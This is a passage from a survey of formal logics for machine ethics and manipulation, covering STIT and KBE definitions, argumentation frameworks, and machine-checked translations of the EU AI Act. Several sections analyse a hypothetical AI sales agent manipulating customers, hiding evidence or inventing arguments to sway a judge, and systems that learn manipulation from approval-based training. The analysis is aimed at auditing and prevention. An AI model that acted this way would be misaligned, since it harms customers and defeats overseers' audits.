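KBE allows i to bring it about that j brings something about. STIT logic rules this out unless the result is already settled, because it assumes that agents choose independently. KBE does not assume this, and the seller model violates the assumption if its four worlds are alternatives at a single moment. In that case, i can choose w and j can choose a, but no world combines i's sales talk with j's refusal.

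Adding that world doesn't easily fix the problem, because if i's choice at w left j free to refuse, an Eᵢ arrow would lead from w to a world where j doesn't buy. Then Eᵢ Eⱼ m would be false at w, and so would the manipulation formula. So in KBE, i manipulates j into buying only if i's actions guarantee that j buys.

Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, think this gets influence wrong. If j acts, they argue, the result must have been avoidable. They keep independence and add a set of preferred choices for each agent. Their definition of "i influences j to bring about p" is

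[i]X[j rdstit]p

where X means "at the next moment" and [j rdstit]p means that if j makes one of its preferred choices, j deliberatively sees to it that p.

In one example, an apple, a banana and a pear lie on a table. Agent 2 likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. Agent 1 eats the apple. Agent 2 can still take either remaining fruit but will prefer the banana, so agent 1 has influenced agent 2 to eat the banana. Similarly, if j prefers the basic plan to the premium one and the premium one to nothing, i can sell j the premium plan by withdrawing the basic plan, even though j can still buy nothing. A stronger version of the definition also requires that j's preferred choices might not have led to p if i had acted differently.

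This is influence in a broad sense, since agent 1 may simply have been hungry and nothing is hidden from agent 2. The two pairs of researchers later published a joint theory, *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021), which keeps independence and requires the influencer to know what it is doing. It distinguishes influence by persuasion from "regimentation", which removes options. In the paper's example, a bot persuades John, who has back pain, to take a drug by telling him that it isn't addictive, though the bot knows that it is. John's wife Ann then hides the pills, which is regimentation.

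Ann influences John under the 2021 definition, even though she leaves him no alternative. Under the 2014 definition she does not, because John's not taking the drug is settled, so he does not deliberatively see to it.

The joint theory also explains how a change of belief leads to a choice. It labels each possible future good, neutral or bad for j. An optimistic agent compares the best outcomes it considers plausible for each option, and a pessimistic agent compares the worst. Suppose i tells j that the premium plan might save money but might also cost more, and j expects the basic plan to make no difference. Then j buys the premium plan if it is optimistic, but not if it is pessimistic. To influence a pessimistic j, i has to convince it that the premium plan can't turn out badly and that every other option can. The theory also distinguishes malevolent deception, where i believes that j's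 new belief will be bad for j, from benevolent deception.

The paper doesn't define manipulation, but a modeller could define it by adding the condition that i knowingly keeps j from finding out about the influence. This looks like a better starting point than KBE for a sales agent, since customers can normally say no. The logic could also express a threat as an act by i that ensures that every future in which j refuses is bad.

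But supporters of KBE can reasonably reply that the STIT definitions work only if j chooses according to its preferences, and a lot of manipulation gets people to act against theirs. A customer who gives in to the fifteenth message because they are tired may buy a plan they like less than the alternatives. KBE covers such cases because it makes no assumption about how j decides. Its supporters could add that Eᵢ describes what i's actions lead to given j's actual character, including its tiredness. Lorini and Sartor themselves accept that an action can be voluntary even if external causes determined it.

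*Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) proposes a framework that, unlike the definitions above, follows a conversation turn by turn, which is how a chatbot would manipulate someone. The framework generates the sequence of belief states over a dialogue, which serves as an explanation of how the manipulation happened.

### Influence that nobody intends

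KBE requires the manipulator to act deliberately. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* describes a designer who asks an automated process for a "good" website and gets one full of exploitative tricks. Many people would call the site manipulative, although nobody intended it to be.

Carroll and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that may learn to manipulate people. A language model may imitate manipulative passages in its training data, and a system trained on approval, clicks or viewing time may learn to use manipulation to increase them. For example, a video service might steer viewers into a long series because they dislike abandoning something they have spent hours on. Carroll and colleagues describe possible definitions of manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

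They analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams, which connect a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the quantity that training maximises. For the sales agent, part of the diagram would be

i's message → j's trust → j's purchase → i's commission.

A system has an incentive to control something if that thing lies on a path from the system's decisions to its reward. Here i has an incentive to control j's trust, whatever i intends. The diagram also shows that trust is a cause of the purchase, a relation that KBE handles badly. In KBE, the statement "if i deliberately builds trust, then i deliberately gets j to buy" uses the ordinary "if … then" of propositional logic, so it is true at world a merely because i doesn't build trust there.

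A system can have an incentive without acting on it, since training may have been too short or the system too weak. Not every incentive of this kind deserves suspicion. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless without one. Pupils can also consent to that influence.

Supporters of an intent requirement can therefore say that a definition based on incentives, covertness and harm still counts accidents as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues accept this. In their example, a system trying actions more or less at random during training happens on one occasion to do something covert, harmful and rewarded. It seems odd to call this manipulation if the system doesn't go on to do it regularly.

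The opposing reply is that a definition requiring intent may never apply to anything, because there is no agreed way to measure a machine's intent. But the proposals that Carroll and colleagues review are more practical than this suggests. In Hal Ashton's proposal, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. A company could look for evidence of each condition, for instance by retraining i in a simulation where trust has no effect on purchases and checking whether i stops building trust. Such tests would also help fill in the lists of deliberate effects, which KBE takes as given.

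*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for intention elsewhere, which may matter for the EU's ban on manipulative AI. One can attribute its designers' or users' intentions, or the product's purpose, to the system, or ask only whether the effect was foreseeable, as negligence law does. In KBE, the first option would mean adding the phone company as an agent and asking what it deliberately brought about. That works if the company wanted customers to buy plans they didn't need. If it only told its engineers to raise sales and never looked at how i did it, it did not deliberately bring about those purchases, and foreseeability is the more useful standard.

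Harm is hard to define too, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For a recommendation system, the alternative might be no recommendations, random ones or a competitor's, and each comparison gives a different answer. Harm is easier to define for a sales agent, because an auditor can compare the plan j bought with the one that j's usage data would have supported.

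Whose interest the influence serves can matter as much as its form. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may be helpful if the agent gives it because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitation if the main aim is to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour. KBE gives both nudges the same formula if the agent conceals them equally well. An incentive diagram can show the difference, because the path from the nudge ends at the person's health in one case and at the insurer's targets in the other.

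## Settling conflicts between obligations by argument

When a regulator orders agent i to disclose its commission and i's employer forbids it, the two duties cancel out in defeasible deontic logic unless the modeller has specified which rule is stronger. Formal argumentation models the reasons behind the two demands, along with people's objections and replies, and determines which reasons survive.

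Dung's argumentation framework ignores the content of arguments and records only which attacks which. Here are four arguments from the sales case. (The letters now name arguments, so d no longer stands for "i has disclosed the commission".)

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a | The sales manual tells i to keep quiet about commissions with business customers, so i should keep quiet | nothing |
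| b | The regulator requires disclosure and outranks the employer, so i should disclose | a |
| c | j is a business that has waived disclosure, so the regulator's rule does not apply | b |
| d | The account records show that j is a private customer | a and c |

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. *The Jiminy Advisor*, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues, lists the main kinds of extension that Dung defined using these definitions.

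| Extension | Definition |
|---|---|
| Complete | An admissible set that contains every argument it defends |
| Grounded | The smallest complete extension |
| Preferred | A complete extension that is not part of a larger one |
| Stable | A conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it |

We can find the grounded extension by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks.

1. Nothing attacks d, so we accept d.
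2. d attacks a and c, so we reject both.
3. The only attacker of b is c, which we have rejected, so we accept b.

The grounded extension is {b,d}, so i should disclose. In this graph {b,d} is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one. The conclusion depends on d. If nobody had looked at the account records, d would be missing and nothing would attack c, so we would accept c, reject b, accept a, and conclude that i should keep quiet.

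Now suppose that the regulator doesn't outrank the employer and the employer's ban covers all customers. Two arguments remain, "I should disclose, because the regulator says so" and "I should keep quiet, because the employer says so", and each attacks the other. The grounded extension is empty, since there is no unattacked argument to start from. But each argument defends itself, so there are two preferred extensions with one argument each, and both are stable.

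Some graphs have no stable extension. If three product reviewers each call the next one unreliable, in a circle, a conflict-free set can contain at most one of their arguments, and that argument attacks only one of the other two.

The grounded extension suits an agent that should act only on reasons that survive every objection. *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations* applies it to duties such as "if i has not disclosed, it must send a correction". Preferred extensions are more useful for showing a human supervisor the options. Letting i act on any argument that belongs to at least one preferred extension would be risky, because in the two-argument graph i could then choose whichever instruction benefits it more.

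### Choosing by values

One way to break a tie is to rank the values behind the arguments. In value-based argumentation, which Trevor Bench-Capon introduced in 2003, each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the agent ranks the target's value above the attacking argument's value.

In Chesñevar and colleagues' example, the agent that has to buy medicine can reach the pharmacy by three sequences of actions, so it needs more than the goal to choose between them. Suppose one plan is the fastest, another the cheapest and the third the safest. For each there is an argument of the form "follow this plan, because it reaches the pharmacy and promotes this value". The agent can follow only one plan, so each argument attacks the other two. If the agent prefers safety to speed and speed to money, the argument for the safe plan defeats the other two and neither defeats it. The grounded extension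 then contains only the argument for the safe plan. Without the ranking there would be three preferred extensions, one for each plan.

Conflicts are harder to settle when arguments promote several values at once. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. The arguments form two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against.

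| Decision | Values promoted |
|---|---|
| Call the police | legality, health |
| Do not call them | responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health |

The paper ranks legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and, last, health. It considers two principles for comparing sets of values. Under the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second, the first contains a value that ranks at least as high. This principle favors calling the police, because legality ranks above every value on the other side. Under the elitist principle, the first set is at least as good if the second contains a single value that every value in the first matches or outranks. Health is in both sets and ranks last, so each set is at least as good as the other, and the principle does not settle whether the home should call the police.

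So whether to call the police depends on a technical choice that few parents would know about. The elitist tie is also hard to defend, since it arises only because the child's health appears on both sides.

### Arguments made of modal formulas

So far we have taken the attacks as given. If arguments have a logical structure, a program can work out the attacks from that structure. An argument then consists of a conclusion and a consistent set of premises that entail it, all of which are needed. Leturc and Bonnet (2024), in *Using n-ary multi-modal logics in argumentation frameworks to reason about ethics*, build such arguments from modal formulas, so an argument can be about what an agent believes, chooses or ought to do.

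In the standard attacks, one argument contradicts either another's conclusion, which is called rebuttal, or some of the other's premises. Leturc and Bonnet show that attacks like these are quasi-symmetric, meaning that whenever one argument attacks another, some argument attacks the attacker. If one argument rebuts another, the second also rebuts the first, so only attacks on premises need a proof. Suppose argument X, with premises P, contradicts some premises Q of argument Y.

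1. X's conclusion follows from P and contradicts Q, so P and Q cannot all be true.
2. Q therefore implies that at least one premise in P is false.
3. Q is consistent, because it is part of Y's premises. So there is an argument from Q, or from part of it, to the conclusion that P contains a falsehood.
4. That argument attacks X.

Quasi-symmetry limits the grounded extension to arguments that nothing attacks. We build the extension by starting with these arguments and adding any they defend, but by quasi-symmetry they don't attack anything, so they can't defend any other argument. In the four-argument graph, d could settle the conflict because nothing attacked it. If contradiction were the only source of attacks, the premise "j is a business" would give an argument against d, and the grounded extension would be empty.

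Defining attacks by contradiction also leaves some conflicts undetected. Suppose the regulator and the employer each have their own obligation operator. "According to the regulator, i ought to disclose" and "according to the employer, i ought not to disclose" can both be true, because each operator has its own arrows to its own acceptable worlds. The formulas don't contradict each other, so neither argument attacks the other and the framework accepts both.

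In Leturc and Bonnet's framework, the modeller therefore specifies, for each pair of operators, which parts of two formulas must clash for one to attack the other. An earlier version, in JIAF's *Journées d'Intelligence Artificielle Fondamentale* (2022), illustrates this with three arguments about lying:

- one doctrine forbids lying in all circumstances;
- another requires a lie when a life is in danger;
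- as a matter of fact, no life is in danger.

The first two arguments attack each other because they require opposite things. The third attacks the second because the duty to lie applies only in an emergency, and the conclusion of the third is that there is no emergency. The second doesn't attack the third, because a rule about what to do in an emergency isn't evidence that there is one.

Modal attacks can therefore go in only one direction, so they aren't quasi-symmetric. Leturc and Bonnet call this highly relevant to deciding a dilemma, and the sales case shows why. Suppose the regulator requires disclosure to everyone, the employer requires silence towards business customers, and j is a private customer. The two obligations attack each other, and the fact that j is a private customer attacks the employer's obligation. Nothing attacks that fact, so the grounded extension contains it and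 the regulator's obligation, and i should disclose.

In the JIAF version's example, an agent advises a user on how to travel. There is a health crisis but no emergency and no traffic jam. The user owns a car but no bike, and must choose exactly one way to travel.

| Source | Advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Cycle | Rejected, as the user has no bike |
| Time | In an emergency without a traffic jam, take the car | Rejected, as there is no emergency |
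| Time | In an emergency, do not walk | Rejected, as there is no emergency |
| Environment | In a traffic jam, do not take the car | Rejected, as there is no jam |
| Environment | Never take the car | Accepted |
| Authorities | In a health crisis, avoid public transport | Accepted |

The only remaining option is to walk. The example also ranks the values, with health first, then obeying the authorities, the environment and economic interest. But the ranking does not affect this result, because a fact defeats every piece of advice that the framework rejects.

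A medical emergency does make a difference. The advice to take the car then conflicts with the advice never to take it, and loses, because saving time counts as an economic interest in the example. The advice not to walk now survives as well. The agent accepts arguments against driving, walking and public transport, and the user still has no bike, so every option is ruled out. This doesn't show up in the attacks, because each attack is between two arguments and no two of these arguments clash.

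Even rejecting the advice to cycle takes more than the attacks the example specifies. Those attacks let a necessary truth attack the condition of an obligation, but the advice to cycle has no condition. Not having a bike conflicts with what the advice requires. To reject the advice as intended, the modeller has to add a rule that an impossibility attacks any obligation to do what is impossible, which is a version of "ought implies can".

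### The Jiminy adviser

Several stakeholders usually have a say in how a product should behave. Liao, Pardo and colleagues propose an ethical adviser called Jiminy, which takes each stakeholder's own rules and recommends what the product should do.

In the main example, a smart speaker made by a company registered in Norway collects data about its users and detects signs of a grave danger to society.

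| Stakeholder | Rules |
|---|---|
| The law | A manufacturer's device must comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR. |
| The user | A device that collects data must protect its users' privacy. A device that learns of a grave danger must report it. |
| The manufacturer | A device that detects such a danger must collect data without asking permission. A company registered in Norway counts as doing business there. |

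The manufacturer's last rule is constitutive, meaning that it classifies something without prescribing any action. Jiminy has built-in priorities by which facts and classifications defeat obligations. Permissions also defeat obligations, because Liao and colleagues use them to express exceptions.

Jiminy first considers each stakeholder separately. Here they disagree, since the user wants privacy and the manufacturer wants the data. Jiminy then tries, in order, three ways to combine their views.

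| Method | Sets of obligations in the preferred extensions |
|---|---|
| Put all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph | collect data and report the danger; or protect privacy |
| Put all their rules together and build new arguments | obey the law, report and follow the GDPR; or collect data and report; or protect privacy and follow the GDPR |
| Decide which stakeholder takes priority in this situation | obey the law, report and follow the GDPR |

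The first method adds attacks between different stakeholders' arguments. This can already settle a disagreement, because one stakeholder's argument may defeat another's. In this case two options remain.

The second method produces an argument that no stakeholder could make alone. The manufacturer's rule implies that the company does business in Norway, and the law's rule then implies that it must comply with the GDPR. This conflicts with collecting data without permission, so pooling the rules makes the dilemma worse. Pooling helps in a variant where the law has no GDPR rule but permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. The combined rules then leave only one extension, in which the speaker obeys the law and reports the danger.

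The third method uses Jiminy's own rules about whose view counts. If the device collects data, the law takes priority over the manufacturer. The law takes priority over the user if there is a danger, and the user takes priority otherwise. These rules reverse or remove some of the attacks and leave one extension, in which the speaker reports the danger and refuses to collect data without permission.

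One of these priorities comes from an odd part of the paper's definition, under which an argument that uses the rules of two stakeholders automatically takes priority over one that uses the rules of only one of those two. The GDPR argument uses rules from both the law and the manufacturer, so it defeats the manufacturer's demand for data even if no rule ranks the law above the manufacturer. The manufacturer loses partly because it supplied a harmless definition of doing business in Norway, which might give companies a reason to stop supplying definitions.

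Liao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car, which has little time to decide, could work through the methods in order and use the best recommendation it has when time runs out. In the speaker example, a device that ran out of time after the second method would have three options, up from two a moment earlier. It would need a safe default for such cases.

Jiminy can explain its recommendation by following the graph. The speaker should report the danger because the only argument against reporting, which is about privacy, is defeated. The argument for obeying the law defeats it because the law takes priority over the user when there is a danger. The user can then dispute a particular step, for example by denying that there was a danger. This explanation is easier to follow than a formal proof, which Liao and colleagues say isn't enough for ordinary people.

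### Weights on facts

Jiminy treats a fact as either present or absent, but a danger can be slight or severe. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) attaches numbers to facts. Ethical principles serve as assumptions, which arguments can attack, while the rules that connect principles and facts to actions cannot be challenged. One argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption the other relies on.

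Suppose a confused patient refuses a treatment they badly need. The hospital's system assumes two principles, respecting the patient's choices and protecting their health. The clarity of the refusal has weight 3, and the danger of leaving the patient untreated has weight 8.

| Argument | Attacks | Weight of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| We respect the patient's choices, and the patient has refused, so do not treat | the principle of protecting health | 3 |
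| We protect the patient's health, and the danger is serious, so treat | the principle of respecting choices | 8 |

Without the weights, this is another pair of arguments that attack each other, so the grounded extension includes neither. The weighted version adds an inconsistency budget, which is the amount of conflict that the user is willing to ignore. With a budget of 3, a doctor can discard the first attack. Nothing then attacks the argument for treating the patient, so the grounded extension includes it. Discarding the second attack instead gives the opposite result, but requires a budget of 8. The system shows the doctor both budgets and leaves the choice to them. Baldi and colleagues say that it "disentangles" ethical conflicts and does not solve them.

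They give weights only to facts, to avoid ranking ethical principles in advance. This only partly works, because whoever chooses a common scale for clarity of refusal and danger also decides how much health counts against choice. On their scale, a danger of 8 outweighs a refusal of 3. A hospital that wanted to protect refusals more strongly could score them from 0 to 20.

In their implementation, an attack has the weight of the weakest fact it relies on. If the case for respecting a refusal requires both that the refusal is clear (weight 9) and that the patient understands the risks (weight 3), the attack has weight 3. This seems reasonable when all the facts are necessary, but it also means that independent pieces of evidence don't add up, so ten moderate reasons to doubt a sales agent count for no more than one.

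### Arguing to win

An agent that takes part in an argument may want a particular result. Suppose i and j submit arguments to a judge, who accepts whatever is in the grounded extension. In the four-argument graph, i wants the judge to accept a, "keep quiet". Agent i holds a and c, and also holds d because only i can see the account records. Agent j holds b.

If agent i submits all three of its arguments, the grounded extension is {b,d}, so only one of them succeeds and i has to disclose. If i hides d, the extension is {a,c}, so two of its arguments succeed, including the one it cares about. So i gains by withholding evidence, without saying anything false.

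In 2008 Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson proved a condition under which an agent gains nothing by hiding arguments in this way. They assumed that the judge uses the grounded extension and that each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. The condition is that none of the agent's arguments attacks another of its own, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. Odd chains matter because an attack on an argument harms it, an attack on its attacker helps it, and the effect keeps alternating as the chain gets longer. In the example, i fails the condition because d directly attacks both a and c. If j held d instead, i would have only a and c. Then c would help a by attacking b, which attacks a, so i would do best to submit both.

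The condition is hard to meet because an agent with a lot of information will usually know something that counts against its own position, and a regulator most needs honesty in those cases. The practical remedy is to give the other side access to the same evidence. If j can see the account records, i can't keep d out of the graph.

Rahwan and Larson's 2008 result assumes that agents can't invent arguments. Suppose instead that j has submitted d and i falsely claims that the account records are out of date. This new argument attacks d. If nobody can answer it, the judge accepts it, rejects d and b, and accepts a and c. The lie succeeds because it defends a against d, through a chain of two attacks that ends at a. An invented argument can help i's position only if it starts a chain with an even number of attacks leading to that position. So lying can't help if the judge can check every argument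 that would defend the liar's position in this way.

An auditor who knows which position benefits i can therefore trace the graph's chains backwards from there and check first the claims that would help that position. The auditor has less need to check claims that i makes against its own interest.

Computational difficulty offers less protection. In 2014 Guido Governatori and colleagues proved that choosing which arguments to put forward against an opponent with private information is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. But a dispute about one phone plan may involve only a dozen arguments, and a computer can try every combination of them.

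### Does ethics need argument instead of strict logic?

Liao and colleagues favour argumentation because moral rules conflict and have exceptions. They criticise classical logic for being monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes a conclusion. People don't reason about duties this way. A manager who concludes that i may keep quiet and then learns that j is a private customer will change their mind, just as adding d changes the outcome of the four-argument graph. Standard deontic logic is also monotonic, and it treats a dilemma as a contradiction.

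This is a good case against standard deontic logic, but not against deontic logic in general, because logics that rank possible worlds already allow a duty to disappear when conditions change. For example, the duty to send no correction disappears once i has failed to disclose.

The two approaches can also give very similar results. Liao and colleagues prove that the largest conflict-free sets of arguments correspond closely to the largest consistent sets of rules when we count only the rules that apply. Input/output logic, with its consistency check, also uses roughly this kind of rule set. So if nobody has ranked the rules, argumentation mostly adds an explanation and gives few verdicts that don't already follow from the rules.

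*Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) turns an argumentation theory into a model for deontic logic. Each possible world is an extension that results from some set of facts, and the rules determine which statements are obligatory there. The construction requires that neither the priorities nor the dependencies between statements contain cycles.

A more serious objection is that somebody has to justify the attacks and priorities. In most of the examples above, the hard moral decision is already made in the input. Jiminy sacrifices privacy to report the danger because a rule ranks the law above the user. Liao and colleagues assume that someone has supplied this rule, and without it the dilemma returns. Similarly, the smart home needs a ranking of values, and the hospital needs a scale for its weights. Dong, Markovich and van der Torre (2021) claim only that comparing arguments can identify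 conflicts between agents and "(sometimes)" resolve them.

Somebody has to justify the priorities in argumentation, just as somebody has to justify the ranking of worlds in strict logic. The advantage of argumentation is that the priorities are themselves open to argument. The law outranks the user only if there is a danger, so evidence that there is none defeats both the priority and the recommendation. A ranking of worlds gives the user nothing so specific to dispute. But if two parties disagree about which priority rule applies, the modeller needs a priority between those rules, and at some stage someone with authority has to decide.

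The two approaches can also do different jobs in the same system. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu use argumentation to make a robot's moral decisions transparent, and use separate logical tools to test how such systems reason. Dividing the work this way seems better than choosing one approach for ethics, particularly since Leturc and Bonnet already use a strict modal logic to establish that each argument's conclusion follows from its premises.

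The modeller also has reason to keep some duties out of the argument altogether. If an agent gives up a duty whenever it meets an argument it can't answer, anyone who can supply such an argument can release it from the duty. A customer might falsely claim to have signed a waiver, or another AI agent might produce objections faster than a supervisor can check them. The company can accept some of this risk for the duty to disclose a commission, because that duty has real exceptions. But it is hard to think of a good exception to a rule such as "never invent a customer's consent", so the modeller should probably make it a strict rule that no argument can attack.

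## Translating written rules and checking them by machine

A computer can't check a sales agent against a rule such as "never invent a customer's consent" until somebody has written the rule as a formula. The formula may not match the rule's meaning, and people may reason from it incorrectly. Software is now very good at this reasoning, so most errors come from the translation.

### Many logics inside one

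Each logic described so far would normally need its own software, and a question such as "does j believe that i must disclose?" would need two of these programs to work together. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a framework that avoids this by defining all the logics within higher-order logic. First-order logic can make statements about all objects, such as all customers, and higher-order logic can also make them about all properties, sets and functions.

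In LogiKEy, a modal formula becomes a property of worlds. The formula d is the property of being a world where i discloses its commission, and O turns one property into another. If R(w,v) means that an obligation arrow leads from w to v, the definition is

O p = the property that w has when p holds at every v with R(w,v).

This is the usual truth rule for modal operators, written so that ordinary proof software can use it. Adding the condition that every world has an arrow leading out of it gives standard deontic logic, and the software can then prove axiom D. Adding a second relation for j's beliefs gives a language with both O and Bⱼ. For a dyadic logic, the modeller replaces the arrows with a ranking of worlds.

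An embedding has to be faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is a theorem of higher-order logic. Otherwise the software may prove things about the wrong logic. Benzmüller and colleagues report faithful embeddings of standard deontic logic, system E and Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic. Input/output logic is harder to embed because its obligations come from a procedure, so they had only done first experiments with out₁ and out₂.

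The software is mainly Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Its Sledgehammer tool sends a conjecture to several automatic theorem provers, which look for a proof. Its Nitpick tool looks for a countermodel, a small model where the premises are true and the conjecture is false. Here is what each tool would do with three simple questions in standard deontic logic.

| Question | Tool | Answer |
|---|---|---|
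| Do O d and O(d → k) imply O k? | Sledgehammer | Yes, by axiom K |
| Does O d imply d? | Nitpick | No. Take two worlds with d true only at the second, and let the arrows from both lead to the second |
| Can O d and ¬d be true together? | Nitpick | Yes, at the first world of the same model |

The third question is whether the rules are consistent. Modellers should check this before anything else, because the prover can prove any statement from inconsistent rules. If both tools run out of time, the modeller has learned nothing about the conjecture.

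LogiKEy puts the logic, the rules and the cases in separate layers. A modeller who runs into Chisholm's contradiction can therefore change the logic and retest the same cases.

### Nine difficulties in the AI Act

In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) read the EU's AI Act several times to find out what a logic would have to express. The table groups their findings and lists the logics they suggest.

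| Feature | Example from the Act | Suggested logic |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation, prohibition, permission | "shall", "shall not", "may" | Standard deontic logic |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | A provider whose high-risk system does not comply must correct or withdraw it | Dyadic deontic logic |
| Agency | Providers, not importers, must run a quality management system | STIT |
| Belief | A provider has "reason to consider" that its system does not comply | Epistemic logic |
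| Time | An importer must check a system before putting it on the market | Tense logic |
| Exceptions | Police may not use live biometric identification in public unless a listed purpose strictly requires it | Non-monotonic logic |
| Vagueness | "strictly necessary", "to the extent to which" | Fuzzy logic |

A single sentence often combines several of these. Under the Act, an organisation that assesses AI systems becomes a notified body once an authority approves it. If the body stops meeting its requirements, the authority must restrict or withdraw the approval. Here one party's failure creates a duty for another party, whereas in Chisholm's example the man who breaks the first duty also acquires the second.

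The phrase "no longer meets the requirements" also complicates the translation. Read strictly, the Act's rule on approval requires a body to qualify before it is approved, so a body that fails later hasn't broken that rule. The duty to investigate it is then an ordinary conditional duty. Lawniczak and Benzmüller also give a version that ignores time and treats the later failure as a breach. Both versions require an investigation.

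### What the tools could prove

Lawniczak and Benzmüller tested only the first three rows of the table. One of their examples combines Articles 16 and 20, which concern providers of high-risk systems. In the formulas below, x is any AI system and l is a particular one.

| Label | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | high-risk(l) | l is a high-risk system |
| A1 | high-risk(x) → O comply(x) | High-risk systems ought to comply |
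| A2 | high-risk(x) ∧ ¬comply(x) → O inform(x) | If one does not, its provider ought to inform the authorities |
| A3 | O(comply(x) → ¬inform(x)) | It ought to be that if a system complies, its provider does not report it |
| Situation | ¬comply(l) | l does not comply |

This pattern produced a contradiction in standard deontic logic. In Carmo and Jones's logic, Nitpick finds a model, so the five lines are consistent. Isabelle proves O inform(l). The claim that the system ought to kill everyone was added to check that not everything had become obligatory, and Nitpick finds a countermodel to it.

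The consistency result is more valuable, although it guarantees only that the lines are all true together in at least one model, which may be an odd one. The proof of O inform(l) is less impressive because it needs only A0, A2, the situation and ordinary "if … then" reasoning.

The formulas also differ from the law. Article 20 applies when a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not comply, while A2 applies when the system in fact does not comply. A provider that wrongly suspects its system therefore has a duty only under the article, and one with no reason to suspect a non-compliant system has a duty only under the formula. A belief operator would cover "considers", but "has reason to consider" depends on the provider's evidence, regardless of what the provider believes. The required action differs too, since the passage printed with the formulas demands corrective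 action and a notice to distributors, while A2 mentions only the authorities.

Line A3 is also doubtful because it forbids a report when the system complies, whereas the law probably just doesn't require one. Lawniczak and Benzmüller acknowledge in a footnote that "need not" may be the better reading.

### Where agency defeated the tools

Lawniczak embedded a temporal STIT logic by van Berkel and Lyon to express which agent must act. Sledgehammer proved most of the logic's axioms, and Nitpick refuted none but could not find a model of the embedding. Lawniczak concludes that the logic presumably has only infinite models, and a short argument from three of the embedding's conditions supports this.

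1. Every world has another world in its future.
2. Whatever is in the future of a world's future is also in that world's future.
3. No world is in its own future.
4. Suppose that there were finitely many worlds. Someone who kept stepping into the future would eventually return to a world they had already visited.
5. By condition 2, that world would be in its own future, which condition 3 forbids.

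Nitpick returns only finite models, so in a logic where time never ends, it can't confirm that a set of rules is consistent or show that a conjecture fails by giving a countermodel. A modeller could still have proofs. For a sales agent, it might be enough to let time end when the conversation does, which removes condition 1.

Two experimental versions of Carmo and Jones's logic add agents, with a simple operator for "sees to it that" whose only axiom is that whatever an agent sees to is true. The first version gives each agent its own obligation operator. It handles contrary-to-duty obligations, but Nitpick finds no model with more than two worlds. The second version has a single obligation operator that takes the agent as an input, so it can state duties for whole groups, such as all importers. It has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, and Nitpick finds no model with more than one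 world. A one-world model is almost useless for studying violations, because the actual world is the only one that can be acceptable, so nobody can break a rule.

### Article 5(1)(a) and its formula

Article 5(1)(a) is the part of the Act that bears most directly on manipulation. Lawniczak and Benzmüller formalise it as

subliminal(x) ∧ harm(x) ∧ purpose-distort(x) → O prohibited(x).

In words, if an AI system uses a subliminal technique, has or may have a harmful consequence, and has the purpose of distorting behaviour, then it ought to be prohibited. The next table compares this with the article's wording, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*.

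| Article 5(1)(a) | Formula |
|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness | Kept |
| Or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Missing |
| The objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour | Purpose only |
| Appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Missing |
| Causing a decision the person would not otherwise have taken | Missing |
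| Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | Harm, actual or possible, which a separate line limits to physical and psychological harm |
| No marketing, putting into service or use | One undefined predicate, "prohibited" |

The formula seems to follow an earlier version of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's initial proposal covered subliminal techniques, and that manipulative and deceptive techniques were added after amendments from the European Parliament. Likewise, the neighbouring formula on social scoring applies only to public authorities, but the adopted wording of that ban doesn't mention them.

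According to *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if all of its conditions hold. The formula leaves out a condition, which makes it too broad, so it would ban a harmful subliminal system that never changed anyone's decision. It is also too narrow because it leaves out an alternative after "or", and would therefore miss a system that deceives people openly.

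Suppose that agent i sells j the premium plan by telling half-truths, that the company's only aim was to raise sales, and that j loses a lot of money. The formula doesn't apply because i's technique isn't subliminal, distorting j's behaviour was an effect rather than a purpose, and the loss is financial. Under the article, i might well be using a banned technique, although a court would have to decide whether the harm was significant. If Nitpick were used to check whether the formula implies that i is prohibited, it would correctly find a countermodel, even though the law could still prohibit i.

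The missing proof doesn't mean that i is allowed, either. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, distinguish two defaults for a system of norms. Under a permissive default, everything that isn't forbidden is acceptable, while under a restrictive default, only what is explicitly permitted or obligatory is acceptable. A compliance tool that displays "no prohibition found" in green uses the permissive default, perhaps without anyone having chosen it.

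A closer translation would read

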